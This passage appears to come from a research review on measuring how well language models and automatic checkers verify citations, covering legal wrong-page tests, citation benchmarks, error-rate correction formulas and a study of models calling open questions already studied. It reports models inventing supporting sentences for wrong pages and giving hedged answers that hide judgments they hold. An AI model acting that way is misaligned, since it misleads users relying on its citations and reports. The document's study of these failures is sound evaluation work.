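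The models caught more of the wrong pages in briefs, between 52% and 83%. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but did not test this. The figures for briefs are less certain because at most 145 citations in briefs named a page that could be altered.

### Confident reasons for missed errors

Verma read GPT-5's explanations for the wrong pages it had accepted. In about two-thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. One passage quoted a ruling that a company's statements "must be analyzed in context", and Verma had changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that does not appear on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason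 to doubt it. A checker should therefore have to copy out the passage it relies on, and a program should confirm that the passage exists.

The same precaution would catch many of the missed errors. When a passage contained a quotation and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. A text search finds these cases without a language model, but someone has to check the mismatches because lawyers often shorten quotations or alter them in brackets.

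The stricter prompt instructed the models to check that any quotation appeared on the page, and not to accept a page just because it was on the right subject. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. With this prompt, every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag citations in general, rather than better at distinguishing wrong pages from sound ones.

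That conclusion seems slightly too harsh. For court opinions, detection rose by more percentage points than false positives did in 13 of the 14 configurations. With Claude Opus 4.6, detection of wrong pages rose by 15 points and false positives by one. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, where detection rose by 19 points and false positives by 25.

The extra work false positives create depends on how many citations are sound. If 10 of the 100 citations in a court opinion point to a wrong page, then at the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt would flag about 10 citations, of which 5 would be real errors. GPT-4o-mini would flag 8 of the 10 errors, but it would also flag about 58 sound citations, so a person would have to read two-thirds of the sources. Both models' flag counts would need to be corrected for the checker's mistakes before being used as error rates.

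### Why a wrong page is only a proxy

Verma's wrong-page test changes the page cited for a proposition but not the proposition itself. By contrast, a lawyer who overstates a holding (the rule or determination for which lawyers cite a case) cites the right page but claims more than the court decided there. In the terms used for research reports, a wrong page is a location error, like the misplaced boxes that Ma and colleagues found in answers about PDF documents.

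One of GPT-5's misses involved *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that workers who sue for age discrimination must prove that their age was the "but-for" cause, meaning that the employer would not otherwise have acted as it did. Verma changed the cited page from 2352 to 2355, and GPT-5 wrongly claimed that page 2355 stated the rule. The case does establish the rule, so this mistake would waste a few minutes of a judge's time, but a mistake about the scope of a holding could lead a judge to decide a case wrongly.

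Overstated holdings may be harder to detect than wrong pages. A wrong page may not mention the proposition at all, so a checker can succeed by noticing that it is missing. If a brief cites *Reed* for a rule about "punishing" students when the court wrote "expelling", the cited page will contain nearly the same sentence, and the checker has to notice the difference. On the other hand, a model that has memorised a famous case may accept a wrong page because the case does support the proposition, and the same memory could help it recognise an exaggeration. We therefore can't treat the 37–61% range as an estimate of the detection rate for overstated holdings, or as an upper or lower bound on it.

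Verma also tried a method closer to the real error, asking a model to alter the passage subtly while keeping the citation. The model often changed text that belonged to other citations, so Verma abandoned this method. Lawyers could make such alterations by hand, for example by deleting "public" from "public university" or by presenting a judge's passing remark as the holding.

In a small side experiment, Verma tested another kind of misuse by replacing a correct citation with a case that the cited opinion had criticised or had distinguished, meaning that the court explained why the earlier case didn't apply. With the ordinary prompt, the models caught between 68% and 100% of these substitutions. These results don't support Verma's suggestion that such substitutions may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but each set contained fewer than 40 examples.

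### Misrepresented content in LePhantomCite

LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes misstated holdings as a separate type of error. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts come from an earlier study in which language models stated the main holding of a real case.

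An agent had to find the errors by searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of each type of error that four systems caught in the 390 texts kept for testing. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other three ran in the researchers' own framework.

| Type of error | Number in full dataset | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
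|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 158 | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 189 | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| One or two words of a quotation changed | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
| **Share of all flags that were correct** | | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

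Most of the misrepresented-content items are not exaggerations, which may help explain why GPT-5's 83% on them is far better than the results for wrong pages. The models in the earlier study had received only a case's citation and year, so they often had to guess what the case was about. Liu and colleagues checked the 300 answers by hand and found only 42 right, so about 258 of the 416 items, or roughly 62%, are wrong answers from those models. A guess may have nothing to do with the real decision, which would make it easier to reject than a holding that is nearly right.

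The remaining items, about 158, come from briefs in which a model rewrote the holding. Some rewrites resemble overreach, such as one that changed "These rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory dismissal to "Any private policies" cannot support one. Others are simply false, such as one that replaced the statute a lawyer had named with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel punishment. The 83% covers all of these together, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 detects a holding that is merely too broad.

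GPT-5's high detection rate came with many false alarms. About six in ten of its flags were wrong, compared with one in four for Claude Opus 4.8. The proportion of wrong flags would probably be higher in ordinary filings, because errors are likely rarer there than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain one. Some false alarms occurred because CourtListener is incomplete. The test texts included 132 sound citations that couldn't be found there, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.8.

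The free database also explains much of the poor performance on wrong pages, because a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Verma's models received the cited page, while these agents had to find it, so the two sets of results measure different abilities. Reports of GPT-5's detection rate for wrong pages also differ. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* summarizes the benchmark and gives the rate as 18%, not 53%.

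Both studies assume that the original lawyers and judges cited their sources correctly. Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms about missing cases, mismatched names and altered quotations, found more than ten typing errors in the old briefs, and corrected their labels. They did not review apparent false alarms about misrepresented content in the same way. If a lawyer in 2015 had overstated a holding and the agent noticed, the benchmark could have counted this as a mistake by the agent. Lawyers write briefs to persuade, so such overstatements are probably not rare.

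### Citing cases from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, without access to any documents, on 23,646 questions based on 1,000 American court opinions. When asked to name the authorities relevant to a legal problem, no model scored above 7 out of 100. The score somewhat understates the models' ability, because only the authorities cited in the original opinion counted as correct, and others might also have been reasonable. But the models rarely declined to answer. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers on tasks that involved finding authorities still named a specific case or citation.

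Telling models not to guess made some of them decline more often. Llama-3.1-8B declined 37% of the time with this instruction and Mistral-7B only 2%. The instruction did not lead the models to more correct citations.

In one LegalCiteBench task, which appears to test support directly, models must say whether a lawyer can cite a given case for a given principle. Scores ranged from 67 to 96, but the wording of the question often reveals the answer. In the published example, the model reads that a principle about time limits comes from a Utah estate case, then must say whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for it. It can answer by noticing that the case names differ. Mistral-7B, a small model that scored below 3 at finding authorities, had the highest score on this task. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models shouldn't cite cases from memory, but weak evidence about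 whether they can recognise an overstated holding.

### Why analogy makes support harder to define

Extending a scientific finding beyond the people studied without further evidence is a standard form of overreach, but extending a legal decision to new facts is a large part of a lawyer's job. For example, a lawyer whose client was suspended without a hearing may argue that *Reed* should apply because a long suspension harms a student almost as much as expulsion. This argument is legitimate and may win, even though the court in *Reed* never ruled on the question. The lawyer overreaches only by writing that *Reed* already requires notice before a suspension.

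The limits of a holding are also less fixed than those of a study. The hypothetical sleep survey covered 80 first-year students, as its methods section states. *Reed* could be read as a rule about expulsion from public universities, or as a broader rule that public bodies must give notice before imposing any serious penalty. Later courts decide which reading prevails, and they may disagree. Magesh and colleagues note that legal opinions are not "atomic facts", since each builds on earlier ones, and that there may be no existing document that settles a new question. Two careful lawyers can therefore read the same page closely and still disagree about whether it supports a claim.

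Verma's yes-or-no labels leave out several things lawyers consider when they judge a citation: how similar the facts are, whether the court hearing the case must follow the cited decision or may merely take it into account, and whether later courts have overruled it. These can change with the court or the date even when the sentence and its source stay the same, so an audit of legal citations should record the court and the date.

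Some points in a legal citation, however, are matters of record, such as whether the court in *Washington* upheld or reversed the longer sentence, or whether *Zubulake* contains a particular passage. An auditor can grade these points separately and expect high agreement. At least two lawyers need to judge how broad a holding is, and the auditor should report their disagreements. When a lawyer extends a decision to new facts, the auditor should grade whether the wording and the citation signal present the extension as an argument or as something the court has already decided.

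## Correcting for mistakes by automatic checkers

Human annotators cost about $15 an hour and judge about 15 claims in that time, according to figures quoted in *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Auditors with tens of thousands of claim-citation pairs therefore use automatic checkers, which miss some unsupported claims and flag some supported ones. These mistakes can make the share of citations flagged much higher or lower than the share that are wrong. An auditor who knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake can correct for both, but with a weak checker the corrected figure can be less precise than an estimate from a small sample judged by humans.

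### What checkers read and what they cost

An entailment model, like the one in the ALCE benchmark, takes a passage and a statement and scores whether the passage implies the statement. It learns to do this from short texts that people have labelled.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small verifier, with 770 million parameters, that does the same job after extra training on examples made for fact-checking. For part of its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences read together, then wrote versions that leave out one of the two sentences and no longer support the claim. This trains the verifier to detect a missing fact. No step in the training recipe deliberately exaggerates a claim, so the verifier gets less training in distinguishing "improves" from "is associated with".

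A judge is a large general-purpose model. It receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and it can give reasons for its verdict.

The *MiniCheck* test set has about 13,000 pairs of documents and claims with human labels. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody planted errors in them. The table gives results for six checkers at 2024 prices. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a checker catches and the share of supported claims that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 100 gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, and this difference matters most for the correction.

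| Checker | Kind | Cost for the test set | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | Entailment model | $7.39 | 61.0% | 22 points |
| AlignScore | Small verifier | $0.20 | 70.4% | 41 points |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Small verifier | $0.24 | 74.7% | 49 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Judge | $4.75 | 69.6% | 39 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | Judge | $165 | 74.1% | 48 points |
| GPT-4 | Judge | $107 | 75.3% | 51 points |

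These models are old, but the results show that a checker that costs 400 times as much isn't necessarily much better. Scores also depend heavily on the material. No checker scored above 60% on claims from answers to experts' questions, which means a gap of at most 20 points.

Small verifiers also have weaknesses. MiniCheck accepts a claim only if a single document supports it, so it would reject a sentence comparing two universities' timetables if each document covered only one university. Joining the documents would fix this. MiniCheck also returns a score without a reason, so the auditor can't see which part of a sentence failed. Splitting sentences into separate facts would show this, but it multiplies the cost by two to four and didn't consistently improve accuracy.

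### Accepting a shared topic as support

Judges fail most often on details. Li and colleagues combined seven datasets of claims and evidence into one benchmark, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes. They then read 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5 and attributed 66% of them to insensitivity to fine detail. In one, the evidence described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted the stronger claim that he had become a traitor, which is an example of overreach.

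Verma found the same error in legal citations. When the cited page came from the right case but didn't support the proposition, models tended to accept it because it discussed the same dispute or doctrine. Telling GPT-5 to check the page itself raised its detection of wrong pages by 14 points when the sentence contained a quotation and by 10.5 points when it didn't, so the instruction did more than prompt a search for the quoted words.

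Stricter instructions have a price, however. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, accuracy barely changed, because the model made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. Asking a model to reason before it answers can do better than that. On 600 claims from AI search engines, GPT-4 without written reasoning caught 34% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 7% of the supported ones. With reasoning, it caught 61% and wrongly flagged 17%, so the gap grew from 27 to 44 points. (These rates follow from the paper's table, in which "false positive" means an unsupported claim that the model accepted, the reverse of the usage here.)

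A judge can also be too strict. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on 250 real statements from journal articles, each paired with its cited reference. Experts had labelled 112 statements as unsubstantiated by the reference, 14 as partially substantiated and 124 as fully substantiated. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to accept a reference if the citing and cited articles seemed to belong to the same research area. The GPT-4 models rejected differences that most researchers would allow. In one case, a statement named copper as an example of a metal catalyst, and GPT-4 Turbo marked it down because the cited article on the subject didn't mention copper.

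Most of the errors involved the middle label, "partially substantiated." Given only a title and abstract, GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsubstantiated references but correctly labeled just 14% of the fully substantiated ones, calling most of the rest partial. An auditor who counted the partial label as a failure would have wrongly flagged 86% of the fully substantiated references, or 41% when GPT-4o had the whole PDF. We can learn little about overreach itself from this test, because many exaggerations would belong under the partial label and only 14 pairs had it. The models labeled between 2 and 8 of those 14 correctly, depending on the model and the material it was given.

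The information an auditor gives a model matters as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues traced 26.8% of the mistakes to the model receiving only an extract of a web page that annotators had seen in full. Extra material can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges detect that a newer document has replaced a cited one. The judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations when given an official record of replacements with some entries removed than when given the texts alone. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified mostly restored the earlier performance of three of the four judges, including their false alarms.

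### Working back from flags to errors

Write *r* for the true error rate, *s* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. The checker flags a share *s* of the faulty citations and a share *f* of the sound ones, so the share that it flags overall, *q*, is

*q* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. Its version estimates the share of answers that are correct, so an auditor must subtract the result from 1 to get an error rate.

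Verma's results for court opinions, where the planted error was a wrong page number, give both rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*s*) | 36.5% | 60.6% |
| False positive rate (*f*) | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Wrong pages flagged, out of 100 | 36.5 | 60.6 |
| Sound citations flagged, out of 900 | 36.9 | 314.1 |
| Share of all citations flagged (*q*) | 7.3% | 37.5% |
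| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 16% |
| Corrected error rate | 3.24 ÷ 32.4 = 10% | 2.57 ÷ 25.7 = 10% |

Without the correction, two auditors would report error rates of 7% and 37% for the same documents. GPT-4o finds more of the wrong pages, but five in six of its flags are false alarms because sound citations outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

The raw share of claims that a checker flags can be higher or lower than the true error rate, depending on what the true rate is. For Claude Opus 4.6, missed errors and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is about 6%. The flagged share is too low above that rate and too high below it. For GPT-4o, they cancel out at 47%, so its flagged share will be too high in almost any real set of documents.

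### Why a small gap makes the estimate unstable

The correction divides by the gap between *s* and *f*. If they are equal, the checker flags the same share of citations whatever the error rate, so its flags carry no information, and they carry very little if the gap is very small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction's statistical properties assuming the gap isn't zero.

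An imaginary checker flags 40% of faulty citations and 35% of sound ones (*f*). If 10% of citations are faulty, it flags 35.5% of all citations. An auditor who estimates *f* one point too low, at 34%, gets a corrected error rate of (35.5 − 34) ÷ (40 − 34), or 25%. An estimate one point too high, at 36%, gives −12.5%, which is impossible.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the gap, known as Youden's *J*, before any corrected figure. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, and without their adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin of error is

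1.96 × √[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ] ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *n* is the number of citations the checker read, *m*₁ is the number of faulty citations people labelled to measure *s*, and *m*₀ is the number of sound citations they labelled to measure *f*. Running the checker on more citations shrinks only the first term.

Suppose a checker reads 5,000 citations, 10% of which are faulty, and people label 200 of them at random, finding 20 faulty and 180 sound. The table compares the two models from Verma's test with a more accurate checker, GPT-5.4, from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). GPT-5.4 was judging whether items from different peer reviews were similar. It recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs.

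| Method | Gap between *s* and *f* | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with GPT-4o's rates | 25.7 points | ±26 points |
| Correction with Claude Opus 4.6's rates | 32.4 points | ±11 points |
| Correction with the peer-review checker's rates | 83.9 points | ±3 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | – | ±4 points |

With either of Verma's models as the checker, the auditor would get a better estimate by ignoring it and reporting that people found 20 errors in 200 citations. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the checker's accuracy, so it ignores their direct evidence about the error rate. Lee and colleagues also identify conditions under which human labels alone give a more reliable estimate. Even the peer-review checker, used on a task it suits, would make the estimate only slightly better than one from the labels alone.

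### Choosing which citations people should check

People need to label some citations that the checker passed as well as some that it flagged. In the example with Claude Opus 4.6, the model accepted 63 or 64 of the 100 wrong pages. An auditor who sends only the flagged citations to human reviewers can learn how many flags are correct, but not how many errors the model missed.

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten faulty and ten sound items, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups according to which group's rate contributes more uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6 at a 10% error rate, the best division is nearly four sound citations for every faulty one. In one of their examples, where the judge catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, about 200 labels bring the interval's full width below 10 points.

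An auditor can't tell which citations are faulty without reading the sources, and a random sample of 200 citations yields only about 20 faulty ones. Sampling mostly from citations the checker flagged yields more, but it under-represents the errors the checker missed. This inflates the checker's estimated detection rate, so the auditor has to weight the results to correct for it. The auditor can also plant as many errors as needed, but these may not resemble natural ones.

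Citations in one report also tend to share an author, a topic and some sources, so 200 citations from four reports carry less information than 200 from fifty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, along with the two measured rates. It then takes the range that contains 95% of the corrected results. A citation audit can resample whole reports in the same way.

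Fiedler compares the correction with another method, PPI++, that makes fuller use of a random human sample:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the full set − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose people find errors in 12% of the sample, and the checker flags 9% of the sample but only 7.3% of the full set. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the method lowers the estimate by the 1.7-point difference multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.4, the result is 12 − 0.4 × 1.7, or 11.3%. The auditor chooses λ to minimise the uncertainty. At λ = 0 the estimate is just the human count, so a poor checker does little damage. With Claude Opus 4.6's rates and 200 labels, using the checker this way reduces uncertainty about as much as 30 extra human labels would.

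Lee and colleagues object that methods like this one can become biased when the labelled sample differs from the audited documents, for example because it contains a higher share of errors. Their correction still works despite such a difference, provided that *s* and *f* stay the same. This helps an auditor who has to use rates measured elsewhere. An auditor who can draw a random sample from the reports under study does not need this correction and should prefer the method that starts from the human count.

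### Why rates from planted errors may not carry over

Borrowed rates are risky because a checker's detection rate can vary with the type of error. In Verma's test, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4.1% of sound citations in court opinions, but its detection rate depended on which error Verma had planted. The table shows the same result, 7.3% of citations flagged, corrected with each detection rate.

| Source of the detection rate | Detection rate | Corrected error rate |
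|---|---|---|
| Citation moved to an unrelated case | 99.2% | 3.4% |
| Citation moved to another case from the same document | 81.2% | 4.2% |
| Citation moved to a different page of the same case | 36.5% | 10% |

If natural errors are harder to spot than any of these, the true rate is higher still. If the detection rate were 20%, for example, the true rate would also be about 20%. The corrected rate also depends on the type of document used to measure the checker's mistakes. Correcting the result for court opinions with the rates that Verma measured for lawyers' briefs (54.0% and 5.4%) gives 4%.

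In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at several levels of difficulty, including 90 citation errors, in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. A subtle citation error misquoted a value from the cited paper by one standard deviation. A clear one attributed a method to the wrong source, and a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Twelve AI reviewing systems then wrote reports on the papers. The table shows the share of planted citation errors that four of the systems caught when given detailed instructions.

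| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (the researchers' own system) | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 57.8% |

Skepthical has to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have fetched them, but it never did so for the astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models knew the machine-learning literature well enough to judge many claims from memory. These researchers judged that general knowledge could expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics.

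These differences would badly distort a correction. If false positives were rare, an auditor who used GPT-5.5's machine-learning rate to correct its astrophysics results would report about a third of the true error rate. The benchmark's "false-positive rate", such as Skepthical's 2.8% on astrophysics, can't be used as *f* in the formula, because it is the share of a system's flags that were wrong, not the share of sound citations that the system flagged.

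Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. Planted errors could be easier to catch, since an edit to one sentence may clash with the rest of the paper, whereas an author who has misunderstood a source will often repeat the mistake throughout. They could also be harder to catch, since natural errors include obvious ones, such as references to papers on entirely different subjects. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a similar gap between real errors and the simulated examples used to train its small checkers. It adds that GPT-4's accuracy of about 85% may be inflated because the answers it checked came from Bing's chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4.

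A different problem affects *f*. Researchers who plant errors usually treat the original citations as sound, as in the two legal studies, but peer review gives little assurance that they are. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience in AI and human-computer interaction. The reviewers they interviewed checked only some citations and gave the task low priority. Fang and colleagues also read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six major conferences. Only one set explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

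If some of the supposedly sound citations are faulty, the measured false positive rate, *f*, can be too high. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4.1% of these citations. All of those flags could be correct if about 11% of the citations were faulty and the model caught them at its usual rate of 36.5%. The true *f* would then be zero, and if the model flagged 7.3% of citations elsewhere, the estimated error rate there would be 20% rather than 10%. This is an extreme case, and court opinions may well be more accurate than medical papers, where about 17% of citations fail. But people should read at least a sample of the supposedly sound citations before anyone relies on the false positive rate.

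When an auditor compares two AI systems, the checker may also spot one system's errors more easily than the other's. Fiedler had AI judges mark answers to biology questions from two small models. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap between *s* and *f* was 38 points on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 9 on Gemma 3's, too small to distinguish from zero. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. These were exam answers rather than citations, but the arithmetic is the same, so an auditor should measure both rates separately for each system. The auditor also can't assume that a checker's mistakes cancel out when comparing uncorrected scores. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic factuality checkers are inconsistent in how they misjudge different systems' overall accuracy.

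### How ambiguous labels change the rankings

Every detection rate relies on the human labels being right. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four large models assessed each example, and people then inspected the 344 where a model disagreed with the human label and three AI judges all approved of its reasoning. They classed 117 as mislabelled and 159 as ambiguous, together about 16% of the whole set.

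Many of the ambiguous cases depended on context or wording. Others depended on what the reader already knew. For example, one article referred to "United", so it supported a claim about the "Red Devils" only for readers who knew that this is a nickname for Manchester United. A few cases involved rounding, such as whether a claim can report 1000.3 as "1000".

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the checkers. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other larger models. It had matched the original labels of the ambiguous examples more often than any other checker, so part of its early advantage came from cases with no clear answer. On the cleaned set, it did noticeably worse than the best model on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

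But the cleaning may have favoured large models. People inspected only examples where a large model had disagreed with the label, so errors that models and annotators shared stayed in. The number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while those labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. Some of the lost examples were probably borderline cases like "Longer sleep may improve students' concentration", and a benchmark without them can't measure how well a checker handles overreach. It seems better to keep such cases in a separate group and calculate the error rate twice, counting them once as supported and once as unsupported.

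A checker that scores the degree of overstatement doesn't force these cases into two classes, but its scores also need checking. James and colleagues score claims in machine-learning papers from 0 to 1 and built their dataset from 10,641 claims. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and falls when one set is consistently higher. The best models without special training reached 0.49. Training on the dataset, with figures as well as text, raised a small model's coefficient from 0.32 to 0.58.

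That model's scores were still wrong by 0.15 on average, more than the gap in the rewording test between the well-supported sentence and the one that left out the finding's conditions. An auditor can use scores like these to decide which claims to read first, but not to determine whether a particular sentence leaves out a qualifier. Because models also assigned the reference scores, the coefficient mostly measures agreement between models rather than with people.

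The correction for yes-or-no flags doesn't apply directly to graded scores. An auditor can choose a cut-off, treat every score above it as a flag, and measure *s* and *f* at that cut-off. To keep the grades, the auditor can instead have people score a random sample. The auditor then adjusts the people's average score with the PPI++ method, using the checker's average scores in place of the shares it flagged. People won't always agree on the grades, though, as SmoothScore's annotators showed.

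## Testing whether a model recognises and states a source's limits

A model that checks citations well may still overstate its sources when it writes. If someone asks it whether the hypothetical sleep survey shows that sleep improves concentration, it may correctly answer that the survey found only a correlation. If a student asks the same model how to concentrate better, it may recommend more sleep and cite the survey without mentioning that limit. The direct question tests whether the model recognises the limit, and the student's request tests whether it states the limit without prompting.

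Developers need to know whether a model can't recognise a source's limits or recognises them but leaves them out. Changing the request or answer format may be enough to get a model to state limits it recognises, but will do little if it can't recognise them.

An auditor can test both abilities by giving a model the same documents in two separate sessions, one with an ordinary request and one with a direct question. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* found that an abstract can sound more certain than the same paper's discussion section, so the documents have to be identical. If the model reads only the abstract before answering the ordinary request, but the full paper before answering the direct question, it may see the limits only in the second session.

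### Forty questions that were still open

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models recognise and state how much of a research question earlier papers leave unanswered. Researchers often ask a model whether anyone has already studied their idea. The model overreaches if it cites a related paper as having nearly settled a question that the paper barely touches.

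Zyskind took 40 research questions from the abstracts of highly rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and reviewers had accepted them as new. Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic could search only for papers available before the submission deadline, and the search excluded the paper that answered the question. Each system then responded in two ways:

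- **Normal answer.** The user is about to start a project and asks, "Has the following research question already been studied?"
- **Forced answer.** In a fresh session with the papers it found for the normal answer, the system must say yes or no and give the probability that an earlier study exists.

Two other AI models labelled each normal answer as "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer counted as open only if it said that nobody had studied the question and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. An answer counted as hedged if it called the question partly studied, or called it open but described related papers as having done most of the research.

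Write *J* for the forced judgment and *C* for the label of the normal answer. The reporting gap, in percentage points, is

Δ = 100 × [Pr(*J* = no) − Pr(*C* = open)]

GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions unstudied (98%) but stated this plainly for only 3 (8%), a gap of 90 percentage points. The last column of the table comes from a second run in which all six systems read the same papers.

| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Gap | Gap with shared papers |
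|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 22 |

The gap is the minimum share of questions that a system recognised as open but didn't plainly call open. Opus, for example, judged 31 questions unstudied and called 19 open, so it must have left its judgment unclear on at least 12. The number could be higher, because some of the 19 may be questions it had judged studied.

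In one of Zyskind's examples, the question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. Sol's normal answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In its forced answer, Sol answered no and gave a 30% probability that an earlier study existed. The paper it had cited tested different privacy settings and used a much longer record of each user's behaviour.

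The systems were much clearer about questions that someone had already studied. When the supplied documents included a paper that answered the question, the systems said so plainly in 88% to 100% of normal answers.

### How much of the question a cited paper covers

A second set of questions allowed Zyskind to control how far each one was from a published paper. Zyskind calls these sets ladders. Each starts with a question that a known paper answers, then changes one core part of it, then two, and finally moves it to a distant field. The core parts are the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design. A ladder built on the sleep survey might look like this:

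| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | Do first-year students who sleep longer report better concentration in exam week? |
| One part changed | Do first-year students who sleep longer get better marks in exam week? |
| Two parts changed | Do night-shift nurses who sleep longer make fewer mistakes? |
| Distant field | Do honeybees that rest longer find their hive more reliably? |

Zyskind kept an altered question only if searches found no paper that answered it. There were 431 ladder questions and another 72 questions in pairs. In each pair, one question named a real entity and the other named an invented one.

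A scale from 0 to 4 measures how much of the question a cited paper covers. A paper gets a 0 if it is unrelated, a 1 if it shares only the topic, a 2 if several core parts differ, a 3 if one core part differs and a 4 if it answers the question. AI coders recorded the grade each answer implied for the paper, and GPT-6 Astra graded the paper without seeing the answer. An answer counted as overreach if it implied a 3 or 4 and GPT-6 Astra gave the paper a 2 or less.

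On questions with two parts changed or from a distant field, Astra, Luna and Sonnet made 138 wrong claims of this kind. In 109 of them, they overstated the paper Zyskind had used to build the ladder. When the same systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims (87%). They also wrongly rejected 15 of 245 correct claims (6%) on questions with one part changed. On the 40 questions from accepted papers, the six systems claimed a close match 43 times. Of those claims, 34 were wrong, and the systems rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked.

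The systems usually had the full text for these checks, while their normal answers relied on whatever their searches had returned. The 87% therefore shows that they can find a paper's limits when they read it for that purpose, but not that they knew the limits while writing. The comparison between 98% and 8% is better evidence that they knew of limits they didn't state, because both responses drew on the same papers.

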